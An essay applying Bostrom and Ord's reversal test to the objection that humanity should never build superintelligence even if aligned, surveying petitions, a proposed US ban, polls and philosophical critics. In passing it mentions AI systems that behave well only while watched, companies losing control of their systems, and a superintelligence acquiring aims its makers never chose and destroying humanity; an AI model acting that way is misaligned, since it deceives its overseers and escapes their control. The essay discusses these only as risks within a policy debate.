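# The reversal test as a reply to humanist objections to superintelligence

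## What is the humanist objection to superintelligence?

Superintelligence is an artificial system that greatly exceeds human beings in nearly every kind of thinking, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. Meta and OpenAI have both said they intend to build it. Most of the public argument about whether anyone should build it is about safety. A smaller number of people raise the humanist objection, which is that humanity should never build superintelligence because of what human life would lose, even if the system did exactly what people wanted. One possible reply adapts the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published in 2006 as a check on opposition to human enhancement. In brief, someone who thinks more intelligence would make things worse has to say whether less would make them better.

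Definitions of superintelligence vary. The Future of Life Institute's petition, *Statement on Superintelligence*, concerns systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill proposed in the US Congress in 2026, uses a much lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A machine about as good as a competent professional in many fields would fall under the bill but would not be a superintelligence in the sense used here.

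An aligned superintelligence is one that reliably does what people, on reflection, want it to do. "Reliably" excludes a system that behaves well only while someone is watching, and "on reflection" excludes one that carries out a careless wish literally. Nobody has shown how to build an aligned superintelligence, but the humanist objector assumes alignment for the sake of argument, because better engineering would answer any objection that depends on the system misbehaving. This assumption also sets aside the common worry that a few firms will end up with all the power. That worry is a serious objection to superintelligence, but it is separate from the humanist one, because a system that served one company's board against what everyone else wanted would not be aligned in this sense.

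### Too dangerous, not yet, never

The humanist objection applies even to a superintelligence that works as intended. The best-known case against building superintelligence, that it would kill everyone, does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would end up with aims its makers never chose, and that humanity would not survive. They want a worldwide halt. Earlier in his career, Yudkowsky worked on what a superintelligence should do if it could be built as intended. A humanist objector would also reject the system he describes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

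A permanent ban on superintelligence can be based on its danger rather than on a humanist objection. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In the announcement from his Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, he argues that companies are losing control of their own systems and calls for a ban on "the creation of systems that humanity cannot fully control". The bill would still outlaw a superintelligence that humanity could fully control, even though his stated reason would not apply to it. A humanist objector who supports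 the bill therefore needs a different reason.

"Not yet" is the commonest position among people who sign things. The Statement on Superintelligence came out on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg Government, in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), listed among its backers the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in force until two conditions hold:

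- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and
- "strong public buy-in".

The scientific condition is about safety and control, but the public one is open-ended. A public that came to accept the humanist objection could withhold its consent forever, so someone who thinks superintelligence should never be built can sign sincerely, as can someone who hopes to see it in ten years. This makes it hard to tell from a signature which view the signer holds. The preamble lists losses of freedom and dignity among its concerns, alongside unemployment, national security and extinction, but does not address whether those losses would remain once the system was safe.

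Much the same is true of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has over 900 individual signatories and comes closer to humanist language than the Statement does. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace", in which machines take over from people as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. This objection concerns what human life would lose. But the accompanying principle on superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) worded it for a poll, is another conditional prohibition, which lasts until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

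The 2026 calls from inside the industry are weaker still, because they concern the pace of development and come from people whose companies went on developing the technology. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January he would support a pause if other companies and countries did too, and that in February Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar about slowing down. By October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up.

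### Who says "never"?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, makes the humanist objection, or one very close to it. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he assumes that the system is benevolent but still objects to it, because he argues that people who live at the discretion of a kind master are not free. He concludes that if AI research could really lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all. Of the objections considered here, his most clearly applies even if the system is aligned.

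Other critics come close to this objection without fully making it. In Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* in 2023, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, complained that the debate had jumped to how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that is about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, or more capable). She would rather have heard people say "We don't need AGI, this is not on the table". Although that sounds like a call never to build AGI, the reason she goes on to give is that the concentration of power has left the public with no real chance to refuse. Her reason concerns who decides, and it leaves open what she would think if the public had that chance and said yes.

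Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who wrote *The AI Mirror* (2024), makes a related but different argument. She objects to describing machines as "superhuman" because she thinks it reduces human beings to performers of tasks. She is criticizing a view of people that the technology already encourages. Her point could support a humanist objection, since anyone who accepts it will doubt that more task performance means more of what matters. But she does not start from the prospect of an aligned superintelligence or judge whether one should be built.

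Anthony Aguirre is harder to place. He is a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, and his *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes using limits on computing power and strict legal liability to block systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Companies would build narrower tools instead. The title suggests that such systems should never be built, but most of the case concerns what would follow if companies built them on their present path: loss of control, concentrated power and mass displacement of workers. The humanist objector must assume alignment, and a good part of the case no longer applies under that assumption. The idea that people should stay in charge could still apply. Aguirre therefore gives the humanist objector a programme and some of the motive, but he argues mostly from danger.

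The word "humanist" also has a different use in this debate. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, wants to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes very capable AI that works within set limits on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and stays subordinate to people. He rejects unbounded, autonomous superintelligence. His version is probably not superintelligence as defined above, since a system that beats every doctor at diagnosis but does little else does not exceed people in nearly every kind of thinking. A humanist objector might not object to it unless the limits were removed or the permitted problems grew to cover most of what people do.

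### How many people think so?

The most recent poll that separates "never" from "not until safe" appears to be Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The public affairs firm first described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as scientific discovery far beyond human researchers and strategic planning that can outmanoeuvre human organisations. It also told them that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. It then asked how development should proceed. As the firm paraphrases them, the answers ranged from never, to only after confirming that the technology "can be controlled and made safe", to through normal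 business processes, to as quickly as possible.

For superhuman AI, 30% chose "never" and about 34% chose "not until safe", the remainder of the 64% who gave one of those two answers. The firm classed 16% of answers as ambiguous, and 16% of respondents were content with development under current conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that for "expert-level AI", which the firm described as performing about as well as skilled human experts, 17% chose "never" and 40% would wait. The share choosing "never" was therefore nearly twice as high for superhuman AI as for expert-level AI.

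The 30% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of humanist objectors, because a respondent who thinks that nobody could ever make superhuman AI safe would also answer "never", and the survey had no option for "never, even if it were safe". The firm also had respondents rate reasons against development, which gives some evidence about motives. Replacing human decision-making was a good reason for 65% and potential extinction for 66%, a difference well inside the margin of error. Among the quarter of respondents who scored highest on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do, the figures were 75% and 79%. But 67% of all respondents also thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58% said so of ending disease, ageing and death.

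Newer polls use blunter questions. Bryson Gillette again polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, and Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. The reported result does not separate out opponents who would change their minds if it were safe. Data for Progress found 68% for and 25% against the Sanders and Casar proposal among more than 1,300 likely voters, as Common Dreams reported, but the question combined the temporary pause with the permanent ban, so supporters of either might have said yes. The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters did not include "never" in its question about a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support. In that poll, 69% agreed with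 the prohibition, 24% were unsure and 9% disagreed.

People tend to choose milder options when pollsters offer them. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, finds that a majority prefer measures aimed at safe deployment to either an outright ban or letting companies do as they choose. CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of 2,051 adults wanted AI stopped completely, though that question covered AI in general, most of which is far from superintelligence.

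The worry behind the humanist objection is much more common than the objection itself. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 62% of respondents saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH).

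### The argument with alignment granted

Few people who feel the pull of this worry have set it out as an argument. A fair reconstruction would go like this:

1. Much of what is good in human life depends on human-scale agency: people's power to shape their own lives and common future by decisions they can understand, contest and carry out.
2. Once a superintelligence exists, even an aligned one, people lose most of this agency. Either the decisions that matter pass to the system, or people keep them only because the system lets them.
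3. Nothing that an aligned superintelligence could give in return, including health, wealth and knowledge, would make up for the loss.
4. This would remain so however long humanity waited and however carefully it built the system.
5. Humanity should not bring about a loss that nothing makes up for.
6. Therefore humanity should never build superintelligence, even if it were aligned.

Without premise 4, the argument would support delaying superintelligence but not ruling it out forever. Someone who accepts the other premises but thinks that people might one day find a way to live beside such a system without losing their agency should sign the Statement and wait. Premise 2 is open to doubt, because an aligned system would by definition hold back if people, on reflection, wanted to go on running things themselves. Sparrow's paper in effect defends the premise by arguing that a master who holds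 back is still a master.

The reversal test applies to premise 3, the judgment that the present world is better on the whole than one with far more intelligence in it. That judgment may be correct, but it may also reflect status quo bias, the common tendency to prefer an option merely because it keeps things as they are. Nobody chose the current amount of intelligence in the world after comparing the alternatives. Under the test, an objector who thinks that much more intelligence would make human life worse has to say whether much less would make it better and, if not, why today's amount is best.

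## How does the reversal test work?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, ask whether raising people's intelligence would have good long-term consequences on balance if doctors could do it cheaply, for example by genetic engineering. They use "intelligence" loosely and think the same reasoning would work for memory, musical talent or skill with numbers. They assume that the treatment is medically safe, so side effects can't settle the question, much as the humanist objector assumes that a superintelligence is aligned.

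Bostrom and Ord also set aside objections that do not depend on consequences. Some people hold that certain acts are wrong whatever good comes of them, a rule philosophers call a deontological constraint. Someone who thinks parents have no right to redesign their children could accept that the redesigned children would flourish and still object. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether such constraints exist and argue only against the claim that enhancement would make the world worse overall. The third premise of the humanist argument is a claim of this sort.

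Even this narrower question has no rigorous answer. Nobody can predict how a cleverer population would run its politics or fight its wars a century from now, and someone who could might still be unable to say whether the result was better. Bostrom and Ord point out that people face the same problem when they marry or back a major social reform, and that they decide partly by intuition because they have nothing better. When people rely so heavily on intuition, a bias in it can lead to very bad decisions. Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, a term they use only for an irrational preference for the status quo.

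Critics of enhancement warned that cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons, and that if only some people had the treatment, they might oppress the rest. The bioethicist Søren Holm, whom Bostrom and Ord quote, also doubted that there would be much benefit, because an advantage that everybody shares no longer raises anyone's social status. He asked what would become of the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge if everyone could go there. Supporters of enhancement found this opposition puzzling, since almost everybody approves of education, which is also meant to make people think better. They suspected the critics of a bias against new things. The critics could just as easily accuse the supporters of a bias in favour of new things, so Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to settle the dispute.

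### Turning the question round

Bostrom and Ord ask the critic whether it would be good to lower people's intelligence, if doctors could do that safely too. They expect that the great majority of people who oppose raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it.

In its general form, the test applies to any proposal to raise or lower some quantity, called a parameter. Someone who thinks the change would have bad consequences overall is asked whether changing the parameter in the opposite direction would also be bad overall. If they think it would, they need to explain "why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they cannot, "we have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias".

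Let G(x) be how good the consequences are when average intelligence is x. Someone who thinks that a small rise and a small fall would both be bad must hold that G is lower on either side of today's level, which makes that level a local optimum. But most points on a hilly curve are on a slope, where a small step in one direction raises G. A flat stretch doesn't fit the critic's view either, because a small step there does no harm. If x can take a wide range of values and only a few are local optima, it would be quite a coincidence for the present value to be one of them, so the burden falls on the critic to explain why it is.

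The reversal test has force only where nothing has been steering a parameter towards the value with the best consequences. A man in the shower who thinks the water would be worse either hotter or colder is probably right, because he set the temperature himself. The test also requires a parameter that varies by degrees, so nobody can apply it to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to abolish a monarchy, without first finding some quantity that the decision would change.

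The test also poses a problem for Holm. If intelligence mattered only for getting ahead of other people, then lowering everyone's by the same amount would do no harm. Few people would accept that, and anyone who rejects it grants that intelligence does some good even when it gives no one an advantage.

The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying this test to its own view. In *Beyond Therapy*, its report on biotechnology, the council suggested some problems with much longer lives, then wondered whether people had already extended life too far. It said that it would not favour shorter lives and did not consider the present "the best of all possible worlds". It then observed that US life expectancy had risen by thirty years in a century while the maximum human lifespan had stayed the same, and dropped the subject. Bostrom and Ord reply that the same question arises about the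 maximum. If the council thinks that both a longer and a shorter maximum would be worse, it needs an argument for the one people happen to have.

A critic can also pass the test by accepting the reversed proposal. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, opposes genetic enhancement partly because he values being open to what nobody planned or chose, including in one's children. He seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. Since he would welcome less of it, he is not claiming the present amount is ideal, and Bostrom and Ord allow that his view may pass. A critic of cognitive enhancement could pass the same way by saying that people would be better off less intelligent, but hardly anyone wants to say that.

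### How a critic can meet the challenge

Most critics therefore need to explain why neither direction is an improvement. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations:

- Evolution may already have brought the parameter to its best value, as it probably has with the size of the heart relative to the body.
- The costs of changing over may outweigh the benefits, as they might if the United States switched to the metric system.
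- The change may risk making things far worse, in which case it can be wise to stay put, like someone sitting on a cliff in the dark.
- On a person-affecting view, which judges actions by what they do to people who exist or will exist anyway, there may be no reason to create cleverer people.

Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these arguments succeeds against safe cognitive enhancement, and say they know of no other that would. But the test is less demanding than it first appears. Someone who makes the second or third argument, by pointing to the cost of new road signs or to the cliff, does not have to believe that the present arrangement is the best one, only that changing it is not worth the cost or risk.

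A parameter can also be at a local optimum for a good reason. In a discussion of inequality, Bostrom and Ord give the example of a person whose welfare is exactly average for her society. Society becomes less equal if her intelligence goes up and her life improves, and also if her intelligence goes down and her life gets worse. Her current intelligence is therefore a local optimum for equality, and someone who cared about equality above everything else could oppose both changes without bias.

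### What follows from failing

A critic who has no explanation has not been refuted. Under the test, we have "reason to suspect" bias, but a biased person can still be right. Someone who refuses to leave the village where he was born purely out of habit may happen to live in the best place for him. Because he gives no reason, his opinion is weaker evidence about the village, but we would still have to look at the alternatives to know whether he should move.

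Bostrom and Ord sometimes claim more than this. They say that with the bias removed, the objections to cognitive enhancement are extremely implausible. That conclusion depends on the test, on their answers to the four explanations above, and on nobody coming up with a fifth. They also infer that if people's considered judgments change after they apply the test, status quo bias must have affected the earlier judgments. This inference is a little hasty, because a person can change her mind when she has no answer to an unfamiliar question, then change it back the following week when she has thought of one.

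The test is also limited because it works in only one direction. An enthusiast who says that more intelligence would be better and less would be worse passes it, even if his reasons are careless or he underestimates the dangers of enhancement. Bostrom and Ord introduced the test as a way to decide between two camps that accuse each other of bias, but it can expose bias in only one of them.

### The evidence for status quo bias

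The suspicion is only as strong as the evidence that status quo bias is common. In the first experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, two groups of students filled in a short questionnaire. The experimenters rewarded one group with decorated mugs and the other with large Swiss chocolate bars, then let anyone trade by holding up a card. About 90% kept what they had. Because the experimenters had assigned the rewards at random, one would expect about half of the students to have received the one they liked less, and far more than 10% to want to trade.

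Bostrom and Ord admit that this may not be a bias in their sense. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, and someone who would be sorry to lose a mug makes no mistake by keeping it. A humanist objector might say something similar about people's attachment to running their own affairs. Bostrom and Ord answer that a person judging what would be good for the world should do more than report what she likes. People's feelings about a change count among its consequences, but she can misjudge how strong those feelings will be.

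Fondness is less likely to explain the answers Californian electricity customers gave researchers. The researchers asked two groups of customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had.

| Customers' existing supply | Chose what they had | Chose what the other group had |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable | 60.2% | 5.7% |
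| Less reliable | 58.3% | 5.8% |

People probably don't become attached to power cuts, but some customers with a poor supply may have learned to cope with them, which would make cheap, unreliable electricity a sensible choice. Bostrom and Ord concede that any single study is easy to explain in other ways, but they say that further experiments have ruled out many of the obvious explanations, such as the cost of switching or the effort of thinking about it.

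The experiments in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) come closer to isolating the bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked some people to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing among four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Other people read that a significant part of the money was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost almost nothing in tax and fees. An investment was much more popular when the great-uncle had left money in it. Participants had never owned any of these investments, so they had little chance to become attached to them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a substantial bias in university staff's real choices of health plans and retirement programmes.

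This work has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original scenarios in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They found strong support for the bias in three scenarios (the investments, the division of a budget and the choice of a college job) but no substantial support in the fourth, about the colour of a wagon. The choices were again hypothetical, so the result is better evidence of how reliable the effect is than of how much it matters in life.

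Experience may also weaken status quo bias. In *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes*, a health-insurance experiment, participants repeatedly chose what share of their medical costs to pay themselves. The bias appeared in the first round. By the second, the average shares chosen in the three groups ranged only from about 32% to 38%, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. But people may get only one chance to decide whether to build superintelligence, so they may not gain the experience that would weaken the bias.

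One probable source of status quo bias is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Bostrom and Ord illustrate it with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme would save 200 people for certain and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% preferred the certain option. Other people were told that 400 would die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them preferred the certain option, although saving 200 out of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so someone who gives extra weight to whatever she describes as a loss will tend to prefer things as they are.

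None of these experiments was about enhancement, let alone superintelligence. Caviola, Mannino and colleagues (2014) try to make the connection in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, but their article is purely theoretical. They list biases that could affect attitudes to cognitive enhancement and find more that would turn people against it than in favour. From this they suggest that public opinion is too strongly opposed to it. However, a count of biases says little about their combined effect, because one strong bias can outweigh several weak ones. They also propose an experiment in which researchers would explain the reversal test to people and observe whether they change their minds about enhancement. They accept that a bias cannot by itself undermine an objection, which still has to be judged on its merits.

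In an interview for Bioethics Bytes, a podcast made with Oxford's centre for practical ethics, Bostrom said he did not know why people have status quo bias, and that he would be much more confident in these arguments if he did. He is right to be concerned. If people stick with what they have because it usually protects them from dangers they cannot foresee, then preferring the status quo might be a sensible rule when the consequences are hardest to predict.

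### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord offer a second test, the double reversal test, for critics who are unmoved by the first. They imagine that a toxic chemical has entered the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other source of water. But scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly enough to make up for the damage. Bostrom and Ord assume that people ought to take it, and a critic who values the present level of intelligence has good reason to agree.

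Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. People's brains will gradually recover, and because the therapy is permanent, they will end up more intelligent than anyone was before the disaster. It would be absurd for them to keep their intelligence at its current level by putting more poison in the reservoir or having minor brain surgery. Yet if they do nothing, they will end up in the same condition as a society that never had poison in its water and took the therapy anyway. If that condition is good in the first society, it is hard to see why it would be bad in the second.

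The general version runs as follows:

1. Someone thinks that raising a parameter and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall.
2. Imagine that some natural factor is about to move the parameter in one direction. Would it be good to intervene so as to keep it where it is?
3. If so, imagine that the natural factor is later about to vanish. Would it be good to undo the intervention?
4. If not, there is a strong case, unless something outweighs it, for making the intervention even when no natural factor threatens.

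The story separates two things that people mean by the status quo, the current level of intelligence and whatever will happen if nobody interferes. These usually coincide, so a critic of enhancement can defend both at once without noticing. In the story, she has to choose between them. When the poison arrives, she has to interfere to protect the current level, and when it leaves, she has to let the level rise or do something dreadful to stop it. If she takes the therapy and later leaves the water alone, she has accepted a more intelligent population, and it becomes harder for her to maintain that such a population would be bad.

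Bostrom and Ord think this version also deals with the four explanations listed earlier. When people decide against poisoning the reservoir, they already know that schools will have to adapt to cleverer children and that a cleverer society may run into unknown dangers. If those considerations do not justify holding intelligence down in the story, they should not justify it in the ordinary case either.

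A critic could look for a difference between the two cases. People in the story might find the therapy's effects less disturbing because they have had years to get used to it. Bostrom and Ord think this is possible but far too slight to decide the matter. The critic could also argue that a society that takes the therapy without needing it sets a precedent for going further. Bostrom and Ord reply by imagining a series of disasters, in which one poison after another enters the water, people offset each with a new therapy, and each poison eventually disappears. By the end, average intelligence is much higher than it is today. They challenge the critic to find the point in the series at which people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

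Bostrom and Ord pass too quickly over the fact that the only ways of staying at the old level in their story are poison and brain surgery, which most people will recoil from whatever they think about levels of intelligence. They do set aside the moral distinction between harming people and merely allowing something to happen, but the horror is harder to exclude from one's intuitions. Suppose the therapy were a daily tablet. Once the water was clean, anyone could return to the old level by stopping the tablets. Most people would probably keep taking them, as Bostrom and Ord's argument requires. But someone who stopped would not seem mad, as someone pouring poison into a reservoir does, so the case for enhancement looks less overwhelming than it did.

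Bostrom and Ord use the example of height to show that the reversal test can favour the status quo. Imagine a treatment that would make everybody four inches taller. Clothes, cars and doorways are designed for people of the present height, so the change would be a nuisance, and there is no obvious benefit in everyone being taller. Making everyone shorter would be a nuisance too. A person who opposes both changes can therefore explain why, and she passes the test. She also passes the double reversal test. If something threatened to make people shorter, they might have reason to take growth hormone, and if the threat went away, they might have reason to stop. Bostrom and Ord add that the example is artificial, because in real life people have been growing taller as their nutrition improves, and nobody should try to prevent that.

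### Does the test offer a false choice?

In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) thinks that critics of enhancement should never have accepted the burden of explaining themselves. He objects to a pattern of reasoning he finds throughout the ethics of new technology, in which an author starts with a remote possibility ("if"), draws a consequence that demands attention now ("then"), and forgets that the possibility was remote. He thinks Bostrom and Ord reason this way when they make their opponents choose between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing cognitive enhancement, which he considers a false choice.

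He also complains that Bostrom and Ord have reversed the burden of proof. People who want action on global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but Bostrom and Ord expect their opponents to justify not preparing for a future nobody can know. He compares this with creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution and, when biologists cannot supply it, claim that the two doctrines are on a par.

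The comparison is unfair. Bostrom and Ord ask only for a good reason, not absolute proof. They explain that a reason is needed because local optima are rare and people often favour the status quo without justification. The test also does not depend on the technology arriving soon, since someone can ask whether a safe treatment would be good for the world without believing that anyone is about to invent it. Nordmann could still object that philosophers should spend their time on something more pressing. That was a reasonable objection to work on radical cognitive enhancement in 2007, but it is less persuasive for superintelligence, which companies have said they intend to build.

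The charge of a false choice is partly right about how Bostrom and Ord write, since they often speak as though their opponents must believe that the present level of intelligence is optimal. But the test itself allows opponents to argue from transition costs or from risk, and neither argument requires thinking that the present is ideal. Nordmann acknowledges in a note that Bostrom and Ord discuss such arguments before rejecting them. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke, who cites Nordmann's paper, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their account of the test and be clearer about the burden of proof, and that they failed to recognize one way of meeting this burden. If he is right, their opponents have a third option besides the two that Nordmann says they are left with.

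Clarke's extra alternative does not answer everything that Nordmann says. Nordmann concedes that the charge of a false choice does not apply straightforwardly to the double reversal test, but he thinks this test makes a deeper mistake more obvious. Bostrom and Ord treat a human being as a collection of parameters that can each be adjusted separately. Nordmann thinks that people are products of their history and that what is good about their lives cannot be divided up like this. He is just as critical of opponents of enhancement who accept the terms of the debate and argue at length against it. A humanist objector who shares his view would have to explain why we cannot sensibly imagine people having more or less intelligence while the rest of human life stays recognizable. That is difficult, because people readily judge that a little brain damage from the water supply would be bad.

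## How does the test apply to superintelligence?

Bostrom and Ord wrote about raising human intelligence rather than machine intelligence. A reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists uses of the test on intelligence, memory and lifespan, but none on AI. A short search of the wider literature found nobody applying the test by name to AI. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, not Bostrom and Ord's own. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) does discuss when to build superintelligence, but mainly by comparing how long people now alive could expect to live with it and without it.

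The parameter has to change from human intelligence to the amount of intelligence at work in the world. This covers all the thinking that people, organisations and machines do, and counts both its quality and quantity. There is some precedent for combining these. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), AI, human enhancement and better organisations are all possible routes to superintelligence, and organisations are already improving gradually. A laboratory might find a vaccine sooner because it has cleverer chemists, better management or better software, and patients get the same vaccine in each case. An objector can still insist on counting human and machine intelligence separately, but the argument here assumes for now that she accepts the combined parameter.

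The argument then goes like this:

1. The humanist objector thinks that a very large rise in the amount of intelligence at work in the world, through an aligned superintelligence, would make human life worse overall.
2. She also thinks that a large fall would make it worse. With duller scientists, weaker institutions and worse computers, there would be more disease, more poverty and more bad decisions.
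3. So she must think that the best level lies somewhere between the two.
4. The level has risen enormously in the past, and she does not want to undo those rises.
5. Nobody has been steering the level towards the value that is best for human life.
6. It would therefore be a coincidence if more intelligence stopped being good for people somewhere between today's level and superintelligence, unless something on the way there explains it.
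7. If she cannot say what that is, there is reason to suspect that status quo bias lies behind her judgment in premise 1.

Premise 3 is weaker than its counterpart in the original test, where the critic had to treat today's level as a local optimum. Superintelligence would be a large increase. If today's level is x₀, then G(x), the goodness of the consequences, could rise until x is ten times x₀ and fall below G(x₀) only when x reaches superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Clarke also thinks the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognize.

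This makes premise 6 the weakest step. An objector can welcome years of improvement in AI and still want to stop short of superintelligence. Aguirre, for example, wants companies to build narrower tools instead. Asking someone like him why today's level of AI is ideal would be a mistake, since he doesn't think it is.

A supporter of superintelligence would do better to ask about small increases in intelligence, one at a time. He can ask whether it would be good if medical researchers had slightly better software, and then slightly better software than that. At some point the objector has to say no, and he can ask her what has changed. This can become unfair, as in the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, because she may not be able to name the step at which things go wrong, even if they have clearly gone wrong by the end. But she should be able to say what sort of thing goes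 wrong.

### Medically safe and aligned

The assumption that the superintelligence is aligned plays the same role here as Bostrom and Ord's assumption that the treatment is medically safe. We have to assume alignment separately because intelligence does not guarantee it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes the orthogonality thesis, which is central to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence and holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. If that is right, we should not expect a machine to share our values more because it is more intelligent, just as we should not expect a drug to be safer because it is stronger.

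Alignment is a stronger assumption than medical safety. A medically safe treatment doesn't damage anyone's brain, but the people who take it might still invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else, so Bostrom and Ord have to argue about those possibilities. An aligned superintelligence would not help with either unless people, on reflection, wanted it to. The humanist objector therefore has fewer bad consequences to point to than the critics of enhancement did. She also can't meet the challenge by saying that she would never trust anyone's claim to have aligned the system, because that objection may be sensible but is about danger.

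### The level has risen before

Premise 4 gives the argument most of its force. Writing let people keep more knowledge than anyone could remember and check the reasoning of authors dead for centuries. Schools spread skills that had once belonged to a few clerks and priests. Science gave strangers a way to correct one another's mistakes, and computers took over calculations too long for a room full of clerks to finish. Each increased the intelligence at work in the world, and each had drawbacks. Few humanist objectors would close the schools to avoid those drawbacks, since humanists have usually believed strongly in books and education.

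Bostrom and Ord use literacy to make a similar point about inequality. They ask people who oppose enhancement because only some would get it whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read when only elites could.

Bostrom and Ord also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of modern humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen modern technology, let alone literature or humour, and Bostrom and Ord suggest that we may be just as bad at imagining what we are missing. This example works better for enhancement than for superintelligence, because the tribe is deciding whether to become cleverer itself. If it were deciding whether to live alongside a much cleverer species, the present condition of chimpanzees suggests that it should hesitate, although nobody aligned humans with chimpanzees, as we might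 align a superintelligence with us.

The historical record has a similar limitation. After every earlier rise in intelligence, humans still decided what to do with it. An objector can approve of all of those rises and think they were good in large part because humans made those decisions.

### Three ways to answer

An objector can pass the test by saying that a decrease in intelligence would be good. She might believe that people lived better before smartphones, or before factories, and that the world already has more intelligence than it can handle. The test doesn't refute this view. But she has to want a decrease in all intelligence, including the kind used to find vaccines and keep aeroplanes in the air. Bostrom and Ord remark that practically everyone would think it extremely foolish to lower one's own intelligence by eating lead paint, and it would be odd to agree with them and still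 want less intelligent doctors. She also has to say how far the decrease should go and why it should stop there, for example at the level of 1950 rather than 1850.

Most objectors will prefer to give a reason for stopping. They then have to name something that would happen on the way to superintelligence but did not happen when people learned to write or built computers, and show that it is bad enough to outweigh the benefits. The obvious candidate is that human beings would no longer be the most capable agents in the world. An objector who gives this reason has to accept any advance it does not rule out, such as software that makes cancer research ten times faster while the researchers remain in charge of it.

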